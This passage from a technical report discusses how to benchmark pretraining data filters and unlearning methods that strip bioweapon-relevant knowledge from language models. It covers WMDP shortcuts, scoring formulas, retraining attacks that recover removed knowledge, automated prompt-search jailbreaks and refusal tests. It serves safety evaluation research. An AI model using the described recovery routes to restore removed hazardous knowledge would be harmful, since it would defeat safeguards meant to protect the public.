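Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, began with the steps someone would take to make a biological weapon, from choosing an agent to building and testing it. Academics and consultants then wrote four-choice questions on knowledge that would help with those steps, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The questions are meant to cover material close to the dangerous facts without including them. The largest category, for example, is research on viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry genes into cells in gene therapy.

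Li and colleagues counted 1,520 biology questions. The version now in use has 1,273, along with 1,987 questions on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning (removing knowledge from a finished model).

The biology questions cover some practical know-how, such as troubleshooting experiments, but they do not test whether a model could plan a long project, use design software or guide a beginner through lab work. Li and colleagues therefore warn that a high-scoring model may still be unable to turn its knowledge into a working plan. They defend testing knowledge anyway, partly because other obstacles, such as getting equipment, may shrink as lab work becomes easier to automate or outsource.

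These gaps matter less for comparing filters than for deciding whether a model is safe to release, because a filter most directly affects the facts a model learns. But they could still bias the comparison. Many of the questions come from open-access papers, so a filter that catches papers but misses forum posts about failed experiments would probably score better than one that does the reverse.

There is some evidence that the public questions are a good proxy for more dangerous ones. Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish and tested two models on them. Each scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning. However, they tried only one unlearning method, and it worked from broad keywords such as "bioterrorism", so it would probably affect both sets. A filter built from the papers behind the public questions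 might do worse on the private ones.

### Answering without the question

Someone who picked the longest option every time would score 46% on the biology exam, according to EleutherAI. For example, one question asks what the enzyme RNA-dependent RNA polymerase does when influenza replicates. The correct answer, that it copies the virus's RNA genome and makes viral messenger RNA from it, is the longest of the four options. Exam writers probably produce this pattern by accident when they add detail to the right answer to make sure it is right.

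EleutherAI also gave three large models the WMDP answer options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Llama 3.3 probably didn't get the highest score by memorizing the exam, because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out.

All three models answered 405 questions correctly. If they had been guessing independently, all three would have been right on about 20. EleutherAI left these 405 questions out of its main hazard exam.

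| Training data | All 1,273 questions | The 405 dropped | The 868 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

(A few of these figures differ by less than a point from those in the study's other tables.)

The dropped questions seem to test some real knowledge too. The two filters lowered the score on them by 24 and 17 points, more than on the remaining questions. Filtering should have had little effect if the unfiltered model had relied on tricks like picking the longest option, which requires no knowledge of virology. In the influenza example, a model that knows the virus stores its genes as RNA could recognise the true statement without seeing the question. Dropping the 405 questions is therefore a cautious choice that loses some useful evidence but makes the exam harder to game. It also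 changes which filter looks better, although the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The answer options for the 868 remaining questions still contain some clues. If we subtract the 405 from each model's correct answers, Llama 3.3 got 291 of the 868 right, or 33.5%, when given only the options. The other two models got 29% and 27%. The filtered models, which were also given the questions, scored about 34%, so much of their remaining margin above chance may come from clues in the options. However, a model with 7 billion parameters is probably worse at using such clues than one with 70 billion. The organisers could check this by running every entry on the options alone and publishing that score next to the normal one.

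### Scoring each answer by its likelihood

EleutherAI's other repair is the cloze test, which gives each answer its own score:

score = (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₗ) / L

where L is the answer's length in tokens and each p is the probability that the model gives to one of those tokens. (Testing software can also measure length in other units, such as characters.)

Dividing by length matters because every extra token lowers the total. If a three-token answer has a total of −6 and an eight-token answer has a total of −8, the short answer has the higher total even though the long one has a higher average, −1 against −2.

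Some questions make no sense in cloze format, such as those with "all of the above" as an option. EleutherAI used OpenAI's o3 model to find 197 of these and kept the other 1,076 questions. The cloze set must therefore still include at least 208 of the 405 easily guessed questions, but a model can no longer compare their options with one another.

The cloze test can underestimate a model's knowledge, which is the opposite weakness to multiple choice. Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, beat EleutherAI's unfiltered model by 9 points on the 868-question exam, yet both scored about 36% on the cloze test. Llama 3.1 8B scored 65% on the exam and only 46% on the cloze test. A model might have learned the right fact and still give a higher probability to a wrong answer with more ordinary wording. A cloze score at chance level is therefore weak evidence that a model has no knowledge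 of the subject, and the organisers should use both formats.

### Removal relative to chance

A filter's effect on the hazard score needs the same correction for guessing that DataComp-LM applies to its own tasks. Let u be the unfiltered model's accuracy, f the filtered model's and b the chance level. Then

removal = (u − f) / (u − b)

Removal is 0 if the filter has no effect and 1 if it brings the model down to chance. It is negative if the filtered model does better than the unfiltered one.

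Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used this kind of correction in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, which describes an experiment at Anthropic. Filtering reduced their model's accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, a fall of 2.9 points, or about 9% of the original score. But only 8.7 points of the original score were above chance, so Chen and colleagues report a 33% reduction (2.9/8.7).

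On EleutherAI's main exam, the same formula gives 42% for the strong filter and 50% for the weak one. In raw points, those filters look about three times as effective as Anthropic's, but the correction removes much of the difference. The studies still aren't fully comparable, because they used different models, corpora and selections of questions.

When the unfiltered model scores close to chance, the formula can make a tiny change look large. A fall from 27% to 26% would count as 50% removal. The result also depends heavily on b. If a model that knew no biology could score 33.5% from clues in the options, as Llama 3.3 did, the strong filter's removal on the 868 questions would rise from 47% to 88%, using the scores in the table above. Organisers should also publish the raw accuracies so that readers can try a different b.

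### Anthropic's experiment

Chen and colleagues tried six ways of finding text about CBRN weapons:

- a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written definition of harmful content
- a model fine-tuned on harmful text, which flags documents that it predicts much better than an ordinary model does
- the same comparison, with harmful examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning
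- a fastText classifier, the kind that won DataComp-LM's filter trials
- a list of names associated with such weapons, which scores a document by how densely they occur.

The team had no labelled documents for testing its classifiers, so it generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU to produce the harmless documents, and a version of the model without safety training answered WMDP questions to produce the harmful ones. The prompted Sonnet classifier had the best F1 score, 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model came second with 0.94. Running Sonnet on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the team built its filters around the small model.

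They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the other on filtered data. Both saw the same number of examples because the team drew the filtered set from a larger pool. They compared three filters: the small model alone, the small model with the list of names, and a two-step filter combining the small model with the prompted Sonnet classifier.

Adding the names made no consistent difference. The two-step filter did worst, even though it included the classifier with the best F1 score. Models trained on the data it filtered scored slightly higher on the hazard questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differ too much from the generated ones, and that a short written definition doesn't capture harm as well as labelled examples do. A hazard benchmark that compared classifiers by F1 on a set like this could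 have ranked the worst filter first.

The 33% result comes from the small model alone, at a threshold of 0.939. The team chose that threshold after trying several, so part of the result may be luck. The generated documents also came from WMDP questions, so the tests of the classifiers and the finished models were closely related.

To check what the filter had left intact, they measured accuracy on MMLU, on its chemistry and biology questions separately, and on mathematics. For prose and computer code they converted the model's perplexity into a score:

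capability kept = 2 − (perplexity with filtering / perplexity without)

If filtering raised perplexity from 10 to 10.5, the score would be 0.95. At the chosen threshold, none of these measures fell significantly, although the mathematics results were noisy at other thresholds. Chen and colleagues describe the model only as medium-sized. They left the study of retraining and of information in the prompt for later work.

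### Unrelated skills and neighbouring subjects

Existing tests work well for skills unrelated to biology. The organisers could use DataComp-LM's CORE score and, as EleutherAI does, the 53 MMLU subjects other than virology, medical genetics, high-school biology and college biology. A fall in these scores would mean that the filter had removed far too much or that something had gone wrong in training.

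An experiment by Li and colleagues shows that subjects close to the hazardous ones need their own score. They used an unlearning method called CUT to remove knowledge of biological weapons and hacking from Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. CUT changes a model's internal activity on hazardous text to resemble a novice's.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5% | 29.3% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5% | 57.0% |
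| College biology | 65.3% | 64.6% |
| Virology | 52.4% | 22.9% |
| Computer security | 63.0% | 50.0% |

CUT removed the model's knowledge of introductory virology along with the hazardous material, but its overall MMLU score and even its college biology score barely fell, so those scores alone would not have revealed the loss. Although CUT is an unlearning method, a data filter that couldn't distinguish a nursing textbook from a paper on enhancing viruses might produce the same pattern.

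Filtering also tends to hurt performance first in the subjects closest to the removed content. Chen and colleagues found that filtering too aggressively mainly hurt performance in chemistry and biology. When Rathi and Radford filtered out medical tokens, their models did slightly worse on MMLU's biology questions but no worse on its questions about other sciences or the humanities.

Virology is hard to classify as knowledge to remove or knowledge to keep. Li and colleagues treat introductory virology as something a model should keep. EleutherAI leaves virology and medical genetics out of its test of harmless biology because they overlap too much with WMDP. This sensibly avoids penalizing a filter for removing hazardous material, but it also means nobody measures the harm to a student who asks how vaccines work. The best compromise is probably to publish the virology score without counting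 it for or against an entry, and to score high-school and college biology as retained knowledge.

The organisers could also measure the loss on articles from bioRxiv, a server for biology preprints, as Rathi and Radford did. This picks up smaller differences than an exam does, but it measures only how well the model predicts research writing. Rathi and Radford warn that loss is a slightly unfair measure of hazardous knowledge when some entries use loss masking, because masking acts directly on the loss.

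### Training a filtered model to refuse

A developer will usually want a filtered model to refuse dangerous requests as well as lack the knowledge to answer them, because the filter may have missed something or the user may supply the missing information. Models that lack knowledge can also produce false answers. Some of Rathi and Radford's filtered models gave fluent but false medical answers, including one that called dry lips a possible symptom of cancer.

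Earlier work suggests that filtering can make this training harder. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that, with two different corpora, models wrote less toxic text after toxicity filtering but also became worse at recognising it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that adding text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, gave a model a clearer internal representation of toxicity. Later training could then make the model's output less toxic with a smaller loss of general ability.

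Both papers study toxicity, and it is doubtful how far their results apply to hazardous science. A toxic sentence can contain only ordinary words, so a model needs to have seen abuse to recognise it. A question about culturing a virus, however, contains technical words that a filtered model has rarely or never been trained on, and Rathi and Radford suggest that this unfamiliarity is a usable signal. In their experiments, compared with no filter, token removal made it easier to teach a model to refuse, but document filtering made it harder.

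They also trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity to test what filtered models could recognise. With filtered models, it separated medical from non-medical text almost as well as with the unfiltered model, but it did worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. A filtered model may therefore be able to learn to refuse a whole subject but struggle to refuse only part of it. This could be a serious limitation in biology, where a developer would want the model to discuss a vaccine's safety but decline to help culture the virus it targets.

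An official refusal test could follow Rathi and Radford's procedure. They trained their models to chat, then fine-tuned them to refuse medical questions and answer everyday ones, and counted refusals on new questions of both kinds. A contest should add a third group of questions from neighbouring science. Otherwise a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything about biology and answering the everyday questions.

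### Retraining and information in the prompt

The hazard score should include resistance to retraining, which is the main reason to filter an open-weight model. Other tests can fail to show how easily a model relearns. After Li and colleagues applied CUT to a 34-billion-parameter model, an automated search for a prompt that would make it answer had produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps. The same search succeeded on the original model within 50 steps. But when they applied CUT to another model and then fine-tuned it on cybersecurity text, it regained the lost knowledge.

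Rathi and Radford's results suggest that this also separates filters from one another, not only filtering from unlearning. They retrained their 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical articles until each one matched the unfiltered model's loss. Compared with the model trained with document filtering, the model trained with loss masking needed about twice as much text, and the model trained with token removal needed nearly nine times as much.

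Counting tokens until a model catches up gives no final number for EleutherAI's filtered models, which never fully caught up. It would be simpler to retrain every entry on the same fixed set of papers and apply the removal formula again. If the unfiltered model scores 43%, the filtered model scores 34%, and retraining raises the filtered model to 40%, removal falls from 50% to 17%. Rathi and Radford chose the learning rate that restored each model fastest, and a contest should do the same, because an attacker would. Even then, the result would cover only one kind of attack, and a better attack might recover more.

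The organisers should not count a model's ability to use information supplied in the prompt as hazardous knowledge. EleutherAI's filtered models kept this ability, and a score that penalised it would reward entrants for making their models worse at understanding biology texts.

An open-book test is still worth running as a check on the exam. If a model fails the hazard questions from memory but answers them when given the relevant abstract, it probably lacks the facts. If it fails both times, it may be bad at reading science or answering multiple-choice questions, so the organisers should be suspicious of its low hazard score.

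### A minimal set of measurements

The following set would cover these points without requiring any new hazardous material.

| Measurement | Reason |
|---|---|
| Removal on the 868-question exam, plus accuracy with the options alone | Measures recall of the forget domain and shows how much of the score comes from clues |
| Removal on the 1,076-question cloze test | Prevents a model from comparing options |
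| Removal on the 868 questions after standard retraining | Tests whether the knowledge stays out of an open-weight model |
| CORE, and MMLU without its four biology-related subjects | Detects damage to unrelated skills |
| High-school and college biology, and loss on biology preprints | Detects overfiltering where it is likely to appear first |
| Refusal rates on hazardous, neighbouring and everyday questions after standard refusal training | Tests whether a developer can still control the model |
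| Open-book version of the hazard questions, unscored | Separates missing facts from poor reading |

A contest on medical knowledge could also test written answers, because they are safe to publish. Rathi and Radford asked their models common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the replies were relevant, coherent and correct. Document filtering and token filtering had both brought the models close to chance on two medical exams. Token filtering did much more damage than document filtering to the written answers, so much of the difference between the two methods had not appeared in the exam scores. A similar test for proxy biology would ask a model to write material close to bioweapons, so the organisers would have to keep the questions and replies private.

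## Ranking filters that remove different amounts

Any filter can remove more hazardous knowledge by deleting more text. An entrant who lowers the threshold until the classifier flags a third of the corpus will probably get an excellent hazard score and a model that knows very little biology. A removal score therefore depends on how strict the threshold is as well as how well the filter distinguishes hazardous text from harmless text. With the same keyword list and classifier, EleutherAI's two-stage filter removed about 2% of the documents in the last phase of training at one threshold and 5% at another. If each filter is tested with only one model, it is hard to tell whether a high score comes from an accurate filter or a strict threshold.

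### The Pareto frontier

Suppose four entrants each submit one model. The invented results below show each model's chance-corrected removal score and its fall in accuracy on harmless biology questions.

| Filter | Hazardous knowledge removed | Biology lost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 1 point |
| B | 55% | 2 points |
| C | 50% | 3 points |
| D | 80% | 5 points |

B removes more hazardous knowledge than C and loses less biology knowledge, so B dominates C and there is no reason to choose C. No filter in the table dominates A, B or D. These three form the Pareto frontier, the set of options where doing better on one measure means doing worse on the other. A company building a tutor for biology students might pick A, while one about to publish a model's weights might pick D.

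The frontier eliminates bad entries without anyone having to decide how much biology a given amount of removal is worth. But it does not determine a winner, and it depends on the thresholds the entrants chose. The entrants could train more models at other thresholds, and the organisers could record how much each filter removes at each level of damage.

| Filter | 1 point lost | 2 points | 3 points | 4 points | 5 points |
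|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 40% | 43% | 45% | 46% |
| B | 25% | 55% | 58% | 60% | 61% |
| C | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 84% |
| D | 20% | 40% | 60% | 72% | 80% |

Filter C, which looked bad earlier, is the best choice for a developer who can accept a 5-point drop in biology. Each of the other filters is best for some other case in the table.

### Three ways to choose a winner

The simplest rule is for the organisers to cap how many points an entry may lose on biology, and the filter that removes the most within that limit wins. With a cap of 2 points, B wins by removing 55%. A would win with a cap of 1 point, and C with a cap of 5.

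A weighted sum puts both measures into one score:

score = removal − w × points lost

Here w is the amount of removal that one point of biology is worth, and each filter uses its best threshold. If w is 5, C scores highest with 84 − 25 = 59, followed by D with 55 and B with 45. If w is 10, B scores higher than C, 35 to 34.

The third rule ranks filters by the area under a curve. For each filter, the organisers plot removal against points lost, starting from zero on both axes (no filter), and join the results with straight lines. Dividing the area under the line by the width of the range gives the filter's average removal. Over the range from 0 to 5 points lost, D averages 46.4%, B 45.7%, C 40.4% and A 37.2%.

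B ranks first under a cap of 2 points, C with a weight of 5, and D by area. D's win is the strangest, because D cannot win the weighted sum at any value of w. C wins that sum when w is below about 9.7, B when it is between 9.7 and 20, and A above that. D has a high average because it does fairly well at every threshold, but a developer will use only one threshold. The area also depends on the range, and A would come first if the organisers measured it from 0 to 2 points.

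A cap on lost accuracy seems the best basis for an official ranking. Most developers could say roughly how much biology accuracy they would accept losing, but few could say how many percentage points of removal would make up for a one-point loss. Caps also suit benchmarks with several retain scores, because the organisers can set one limit for general ability and another for neighbouring science, whereas a weighted sum would need an exchange rate between removal and each score.

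The main weakness of a cap is that it separates a loss of 1.9 points sharply from a loss of 2.1, when a gap that small could easily be noise. Organisers could reduce this problem by ranking entries at two or three caps and publishing the full curves. Each extra filter threshold requires training another model, so a contest could test only a few per filter.

### Rankings in published work

Glarou and Jaggi used something close to a cap when they compared token filtering with DETER, their method of adding suppression steps to pretraining. They chose the share of tokens to filter so that both methods would raise the model's loss on general text by about the same amount. They also tested RMU, the unlearning method, on a model trained on document-filtered data. The table gives their results for models with 521 million parameters. The first three columns show the change in loss compared with an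 unfiltered model. For medicine and biology, this is the loss on the correct answers to exam questions, so a higher number means the model assigns those answers a lower probability.

| Method | General text | Medical answers | Biology answers | Retraining tokens to match the unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +1.37 | +0.40 | 0.12 million |
| Token filtering | +0.03 | +2.61 | +0.72 | 0.18 million |
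| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.04 | +5.10 | +1.01 | 0.16 million |
| DETER | +0.04 | +4.79 | +0.70 | 1.58 million |

The last three methods have nearly the same effect on general text, so a cap on that measure would admit all of them or none. Among them, RMU ranks first on medical answers, but someone with the model's weights could undo it with a tenth of the retraining needed to undo DETER. RMU also did more damage to biology, which a cap on general text alone would miss. The organisers therefore have to choose the hazard measure and the retain measures before they can apply any ranking rule.

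In the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, the ranking of the strict and weak filters depends on the retain domain. The strict filter dominates if the retain domain is general knowledge. If it is medicine, chemistry and earth science, neither filter dominates, because the strict one does far more damage than the weak one.

To compare several versions of their token classifier, Rathi and Radford set each one's threshold to flag exactly 20% of tokens, so that none could win by being stricter. For each classifier, they trained models of several sizes up to 521 million parameters, plotted medical loss against non-medical loss, and measured the area under the curve. More accurate classifiers generally had larger areas. This is a sensible way to compare classifiers within a project, but a contest that fixed the share of text to remove would put a very precise filter at a disadvantage.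 If only 1% of a corpus is hazardous, a filter that has to remove 20% of the corpus must delete a lot of harmless text.

### The threshold sweep

Rathi and Radford trained models across a range of thresholds in their main comparison of token and document filtering, as in the second invented table.

The paper's forget domain was medicine, defined by what would be useful in a clinic. It included symptoms, treatments, drugs, human physiology and immunology, but excluded psychology, public health, pregnancy and non-medical genetics. Models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were trained on FineWeb-Edu with about 20 tokens per parameter.

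For the sweep, they adjusted both classifiers to flag between 3% and 50% of all tokens, trained a 521-million-parameter model at each setting, and measured its loss on medical and biology articles. At any given medical loss, the models trained with token filtering had a lower loss on biology than those trained with document filtering. When one filter is better across the whole range like this, ranking by a cap, a weighted sum or an area gives the same winner.

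This seems to be because medical text is scattered thinly across the web, while a document filter must keep or remove whole documents. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens, and in 37% of them, more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical.

Stricter thresholds looked better for larger models. In a separate sweep with loss masking, removing more tokens moved the larger models closer to the ideal of high medical loss and low non-medical loss, although it also made them worse overall. Rathi and Radford think large models can learn what they need from the harmless text that remains. A ranking made with small models may therefore favour filters that are too lenient for large ones.

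Quality filters may show a similar effect. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) projects that models trained on raw Common Crawl would eventually overtake models trained on the filtered versions it tested. This could take up to about 10^30 operations, more than a hundred million times the compute for one run at DataComp-LM's 7B-1x scale.

### Effective compute slowdown

A rise in loss is hard to interpret without some reference point. As Shilov and colleagues point out, reducing a model's loss from 10 to 9 takes much less compute than reducing it from 3 to 2. Effective compute slowdown deals with this by asking how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to be as bad at the forget domain as the filtered model is. The calculation has four steps:

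1. Train unfiltered models of several sizes. Record the compute C used for each and its loss L on text from the forget domain, then fit the curve L = αC^(−β), as Shilov and colleagues did for Wikipedia. If both axes are logarithmic, this curve is a straight line with slope −β.
2. Train a model on filtered data with compute C_f, and measure its loss L_f on the same text.
3. Find the compute C_b at which the unfiltered curve reaches that loss. Setting αC_b^(−β) equal to L_f gives C_b = (α/L_f)^(1/β).
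4. Divide to get the slowdown, C_f/C_b.

There is a useful shortcut. If L_u is the loss of an unfiltered model trained with the same compute as the filtered one, then L_u = αC_f^(−β), and the slowdown equals

(L_f/L_u)^(1/β)

Suppose β is 0.05 and both models train with 10^20 operations. The unfiltered model has a medical loss of 3.00 and the filtered model 3.45, which is 1.15 times as high. The slowdown is 1.15^20, or about 16, so an unfiltered model could reach a loss of 3.45 with about a sixteenth of the compute, or 6 × 10^18 operations.

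Rathi and Radford use the same idea, but they draw straight lines between neighbouring unfiltered models on the logarithmic plot instead of fitting one curve to all of them. (Their appendix inverts the ratio, as C_b/C_f, which would turn a slowdown of 16 into 1/16.) The compute penalty that Shilov and colleagues report is the same quantity in another form, and a penalty of 95% corresponds to a slowdown of 20.

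Rathi and Radford found that, for models with 1.8 billion parameters, token removal caused a slowdown of over 7,000 and document filtering a slowdown of about 30. These slowdowns can be converted to model sizes, because compute rises with the square of model size when training tokens rise in step with parameters. The model trained on document-filtered data predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. The model trained with token removal does about as well as an unfiltered model with only about 22 million.

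But these two results come from one threshold per filter. Outside the sweeps, Rathi and Radford set each classifier at the threshold with the best F1 score, so one filter may have been stricter than the other. The slowdowns show how much medicine each filter removed at its threshold. The evidence that token filtering is the better method comes from the threshold sweep.

### Why the slowdown grows with model size

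For both kinds of filtering, the slowdown was greater in larger models. The filtered models still got better at medical text as they grew, but they improved more slowly than the unfiltered ones.

If the filtered models follow their own curve with a smaller exponent β′, the slowdown grows in proportion to C^(1 − β′/β). For example, if β is 0.05 and β′ is 0.03, ten times as much compute multiplies the slowdown by about 2.5, even though the filtered model's loss falls.

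The same pattern appears in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data. They trained unfiltered and filtered models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. One test measured the rank correlation between the models' predictions of how mutations would affect a protein and laboratory results. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the unfiltered model's score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 and the filtered model's by 0.071, about a third as much. On other proteins, both rose by about 0.23. According to Maiwald and colleagues, Roland and colleagues (2026) also found that filtering has a larger effect in larger models, using language models with up to 5 billion parameters.

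A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release should consider what the model can do as well as its slowdown, because a very large filtered model could have an enormous slowdown and still perform better in the forget domain than a small unfiltered one.

The measure is more useful for comparing design choices. When Rathi and Radford started filtering 40% of the way through training, the slowdown was about a tenth as large as when they filtered from the start. When they flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. An exam might not detect such differences in models this small.

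### Whether other tests agree

Ranking the filters by how hard they are to undo with retraining gives the same order as ranking them by slowdown, but the gap between them is much smaller. In the largest models that Rathi and Radford trained, token removal was about nine times as hard to undo as document filtering, while its slowdown was over 200 times as large. Document filtering was only 1.5 times as hard to undo as RMU.

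Glarou and Jaggi repeated the comparison between document filtering and token removal on the same corpus and found a smaller advantage for token removal. It needed 1.3 times as much retraining text as document filtering at 113 million parameters, 1.5 times as much at the two middle sizes and 2.2 times as much at one billion. The gap seems to grow with model size, which might explain part of the difference from the earlier result. Their filters also removed different shares of the text, and they used a different optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter updates.

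Glarou and Jaggi's figures raise some doubt about how much token filtering improves the trade-off. At every size, document filtering raised the loss on medical answers about three to four times as much as the loss on biology answers. Token filtering raised both losses more, but in nearly the same ratio. This is consistent with the threshold sweep, because they tested document filtering at only one threshold, and a stricter document filter might have raised the biology loss much more.

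It is also unclear whether larger models need more or less retraining as a share of their original training. Rathi and Radford found that this share fell with model size for every method they used, and fell fastest for RMU. Maiwald and colleagues found that it rose with size in their protein models. The disagreement may come from the training budgets, since Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text while Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on about 315 billion tokens. Even so, recovering the largest protein model's performance on viral proteins cost no more than about $80 in chip time.

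The written answers show what the difference between the methods looks like in practice. Rathi and Radford asked their chat models how adults usually get botulism. The model trained with document filtering blamed contaminated food, which is right, but went on to name the wrong bacteria. The model trained with loss masking suggested bullying, peer pressure and social media. The model trained with token removal described botulism as a kind of cell growth. Over the whole set of health questions, token filtering made correct answers at least ten times rarer than in the unfiltered model. (Their text says ten times, and a caption says up to twenty.)

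The methods rank differently on the refusal test. The model with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more everyday questions, while the model with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions. The model with document filtering refused everyday questions almost as often as health questions. A developer who cares mainly about refusals might therefore prefer no filter to a document filter, although the document filter removes far more medical knowledge.

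### How far to trust the slowdown

The main advantage of effective compute slowdown is that it works with models too weak to pass an exam. It also puts models of different sizes on a common scale, unlike raw losses and exam scores.

However, loss is an imperfect measure of what a model can do. Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, point out that it depends only on the probability a model gives to the correct token, and not on whether a wrong token is more probable. Suppose two models each give the correct token a probability of 0.4. If the most probable wrong token has a probability of 0.3 in the first model and 0.5 in the second, the two have the same loss, but only the first would normally output the correct token.

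A model's average loss on medical text can also be high because it predicts a few words very badly, even if it predicts the rest well. Shilov and colleagues checked for this by plotting the loss on each biology token separately. The losses had risen across a broad range of tokens, which suggests that their method removed knowledge and not just a few words. A contest could require the same plot from every entrant.

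When token filtering is compared with document filtering, loss masking has an unfair advantage on this measure because it acts directly on the loss. The test articles probably increase this advantage. Rathi and Radford removed unrelated tokens from the articles using the same labelling tool that produced the token classifier's training labels, so the test concentrates on the kind of words that the token filter was built to find.

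The size of the 7,000 figure is also doubtful because it probably depends on extending the line well beyond the smallest unfiltered model, where nobody has checked that it stays straight. The largest model in the series used about 890 times as much compute as the smallest, so an unfiltered model with 1/7,000 of the largest model's compute would be smaller than any of them. Rathi and Radford did build a 13-million-parameter model, but they describe using it only as part of a classifier. The estimate of 30 for document filtering is well within the 890-fold range. The 99% penalty that Shilov and colleagues report for SGTM has the same weakness as the 7,000 figure, because it corresponds to a slowdown of 100 and the compute for their unfiltered models covered only a 56-fold range.

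The formula also magnifies small errors because it raises the ratio of losses to a high power. In the worked example, a 1% error in the filtered model's loss would change the slowdown by about 22%. If β were 0.04 instead of 0.05, the same losses would give a slowdown of 33 instead of 16. On the example's invented curve, slowdowns of 30 and 7,000 correspond to losses about 19% and 56% above the unfiltered model's. The second slowdown is more than 200 times the first, but the rise in loss is only about three times as large.

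The organisers could still publish a slowdown for every entry if they train enough small unfiltered models to cover the range and report any slowdown beyond it as a lower bound. They should also calculate the slowdown for neighbouring biology, because a filter that slows learning equally in both domains has only made the model worse. Removal on the hazard exams under a cap is a safer basis for the official ranking, especially if document filters and token filters compete in the same table.

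## Model size, noise and cost

Most of the models in DataComp-LM's experiments do little better than guessing on a four-choice exam, and the ones that do better take thousands of chip-hours to train. Small gaps between exam scores can also be due to chance, and organisers can reduce this noise only by paying for more questions and more training runs.

### Models that score near chance

DataComp-LM has no hazard exam, but MMLU is a fair guide to how its models would do on one. EleutherAI's unfiltered model scored about the same on both, with 45% on MMLU and 43% on the main hazard exam. *DataComp-LM* reports these MMLU scores, where chance is 25%:

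| Scale | Training data | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1B-1x | DCLM-Baseline, alone or with one added source | 24.4% to 26.5% |
| 7B-1x | 16 combinations of data and training settings | 24.2% to 29.2% |
| 7B-1x | DCLM-Baseline with the final training settings | 38.3% |
| 7B-2x | FineWeb-Edu | 37.3% |
| 7B-2x | DCLM-Baseline | 50.8% |

The 412-million-parameter models are smaller than the 1B-1x models and are trained on less text, so they should do no better. The 2.8-billion-parameter scale falls between two scales at which most models score close to chance, so it is probably not much use either. At these sizes, a filter that removed nothing would get nearly the same hazard score as a perfect one.

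Training settings can matter as much as model size. At 7B-1x, the organisers tried a higher learning rate (the size of each update to the parameters) together with a lower weight decay (a pull that keeps the parameters small). The MMLU score rose from 29.2% to 38.3% for a model trained on quality-filtered text, but only from 25.4% to 25.5% for one trained without the quality filter. The filter's apparent benefit was therefore about 4 points with the old settings and 13 with the new ones. Organisers of a hazard contest should therefore tune the training settings on the unfiltered data before making them final.

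A model can score near chance even if it has learned some of the answers. DataComp-LM's test software compares the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, so a small model may give the text of the right answer a high probability but fail to connect it to its letter. The organisers also tried LightEval, which compares the probabilities of the full answers, much as EleutherAI's cloze test does. With this method, models with about a billion parameters scored above chance on MMLU, but stronger models were harder to tell apart. Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B all scored between 43% and 44%, compared with 56% to 62% when they chose letters.

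A contest with small models should therefore score full answers, but even that may not be enough to show a filter's effect. EleutherAI's unfiltered model scored only 36% on the hazard cloze test after 550 billion tokens. A model at 1B-1x is trained on about a twentieth as much text and has a fifth as many parameters, so it may learn very little hazardous knowledge even without a filter.

### Whether small runs predict large ones

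Small runs would still be useful if they ranked filters in the same order as large ones, and for general ability they seem to. The organisers compared ten ways of curating data at several scales. The correlation with the results at 7B-1x was 0.838 for the smallest models, 0.956 at 1B-1x and 0.982 at 3B-1x, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. One run at the smallest scale takes 26 chip-hours, compared with 3,700 at 7B-1x. With only ten methods, however, the usual formula gives a wide 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.838, from about 0.44 to 0.96.

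Hazard scores may not correlate as well, for two reasons. First, the CORE tasks suit small models, whereas a hazard exam tests rare facts that small models mostly haven't learned. Second, a high correlation is easier to get when the entries differ a lot. Datasets in the 7B-1x experiments differ by several points on CORE, while EleutherAI's four filters scored within 3 points of each other on the hazard exam.

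Two deduplication settings in *DataComp-LM* show how a small run can mislead. One setting deletes repeated passages as short as 5 tokens, which can remove common lines such as "1 stick of butter" from recipes. The other ignores repeats shorter than 20 tokens.

| Shortest repeat deleted | CORE, 7B-1x | CORE, 7B-2x | MMLU, 7B-1x | MMLU, 7B-2x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 40.6 | 44.5 | 26.3% | 32.5% |
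| 20 tokens | 39.7 | 45.8 | 28.4% | 43.6% |

At 7B-1x, the first setting looks slightly better on CORE and slightly worse on MMLU. With twice as much training text, it is 11 points worse on MMLU, while the CORE scores still barely differ. Hazard filters could easily show the same pattern, since they also affect specific knowledge much more than general ability.

### The learning-rate problem

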